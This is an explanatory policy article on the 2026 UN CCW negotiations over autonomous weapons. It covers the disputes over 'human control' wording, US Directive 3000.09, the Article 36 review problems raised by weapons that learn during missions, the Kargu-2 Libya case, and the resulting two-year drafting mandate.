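The chair had deleted the number of engagements from the draft because "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the term back. Norway explained that requiring new permission after a set number of attacks gives people a practical chance to check the weapon's results.

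Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore and Finland thought this would require constant control. Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off the attack, and that an autonomous weapon can abort even after that point because it has its own sensors. This is an advantage if the weapon recognises a reason to abort, but a network that mistakes an aid convoy for a military column won't recognise one.

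Norway proposed a compromise that would require people to be able to act on a judgement whenever the law requires one. This would allow air defence to run by itself for 20 seconds but still require a link or a short mission for the drone over the town.

### The US objection to "human control"

The United States opposed the term "human control" and at the March session proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to an analysis by two outside researchers, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US repeatedly argues that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards of control would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. The US also argues that no single threshold suits every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less human input than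 a munition searching for targets in a city.

Many delegations rejected the American wording as too weak to protect civilians, according to the campaigner Laura Varella's account of the session, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). But the two sides were closer than their wording suggests. The December draft called for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which allows for differences between weapons, and by September many supporters of human control accepted that it doesn't have to be constant or direct.

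Pakistan's delegate identified the remaining difference, which is between care (a standard of conduct) and capacity (an ability to act). If the rule requires only care, a commander who studied the test reports diligently has complied, even if the weapon could do things no one was able to limit. This matters particularly for learned policies, which even careful people can misjudge.

The chair eventually reversed the wording to "control and human judgment", which Israel and the United Kingdom supported. Pakistan objected that it sounded as if a machine could control itself. The British delegate replied to a similar concern that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a weapon needs. This is true of the X-62A, whose automatic limits can disengage a learned policy faster than a pilot could, although people still have to choose those limits and check that they work.

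American policy at home is in some ways more demanding than the American position in Geneva. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews. The annotated edition by the think tank CNAS (2023) shows that the directive applies to design and development, which the Geneva report no longer mentions, as well as to use. But the directive is the department's own policy, so a later administration can change it without asking other states. The word "appropriate" also lets the people who want to use the weapon decide how much human judgement is needed.

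### Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. Each state carries out its own reviews. The United States and Turkey are not members, though the US conducts reviews under its own rules.

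Such a review assumes that the weapon in use will behave like the one reviewers examined, but learning in use undermines this assumption. A drone that updates its network once a minute during a two-hour flight produces 120 versions, and a fleet of 50 drones that learn separately produces 6,000, of which reviewers might have examined only the first.

The amount of testing required adds to the problem. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Strictly speaking, they have to start the count again after each update, because the earlier trials tested a different version. Repeating the trials may take only an hour in a simulator, but it takes 300 days on a test range at ten trials a day.

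The December draft asked states to review modifications with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It didn't specify whether these include modifications the weapon makes to itself. States disputed a qualifier again in September, when Mexico and Belgium had concerns about the word "substantial" in the paragraph on reviews. Such a word is hard to apply to a neural network, because changing a few of its numbers can alter what it recognises, while changing millions may alter very little. Reviewers would have to run tests to measure the change in behaviour.

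One option is to review fixed limits instead of every version of the policy. If a separate system keeps the drone inside its area and shuts it down on time, reviewers can check that system once, and their result holds however much the policy learns. This works for area, duration and number of engagements, but not for deciding whether an object is a lawful target, because no simple limit covers that.

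A state could therefore freeze the part that recognises targets and let only the navigation learn, which would fit Turkey's reading of 36D. However, the two parts are not completely separate, because a drone that learns to fly lower to avoid fire will see vehicles from angles that were missing from the recognition tests. Reviewers would need to test recognition at all the heights and angles that the navigation could learn to use.

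A weapon can also change without learning. Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the components that find, check and attack a target may differ from one attack to the next. Under the new description, the combination that counts as a weapon can therefore vary too. Sari adds that equipment merely capable of supplying targeting data might need an Article 36 review, and that it is unclear whether the group intended this.

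### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack concerns the Kargu-2, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that during fighting there in 2020, drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had pursued retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

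The panel's account doesn't establish that a robot killed people on its own initiative, though many news reports concluded that this had happened for the first time. The account describes what the weapons could do but doesn't identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or anyone who died in one. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control, and STM has said that an operator has to approve an attack.

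There is also no good reason to treat the case as trial-and-error learning. STM has advertised machine learning for recognising objects. Developers usually train such recognition on images labelled with the right answer, then freeze it so that it stops learning. A drone like this could attack the wrong object, but it wouldn't have discovered a new tactic or changed its own mission. If the Kargu-2 did attack autonomously, the clauses on foreseeable effects, target types and area would matter more than the clause on real-time learning.

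### Two more years of talks

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, which had to decide what to do next. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules by early September, including 70 CCW members, a majority. Russia and the United States opposed a new binding instrument, saying existing law is sufficient (bdnews24 (2026), carrying a Reuters report). Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria's delegate replied that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the questions left open by the last one.

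In October, seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the treaty) in 2027, while the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The conference accepted the longer period without the commitment to a protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed on 21 November to have the expert group spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate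 to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

Both assessments are defensible. The task has advanced, because the earlier mandate was for "elements" of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the states that objected to the clause on mission parameters can block its wording again under the consensus rule. A voluntary framework would let each state decide, within existing law, how much a weapon may learn during a mission, and a protocol would bind only the states that join it.
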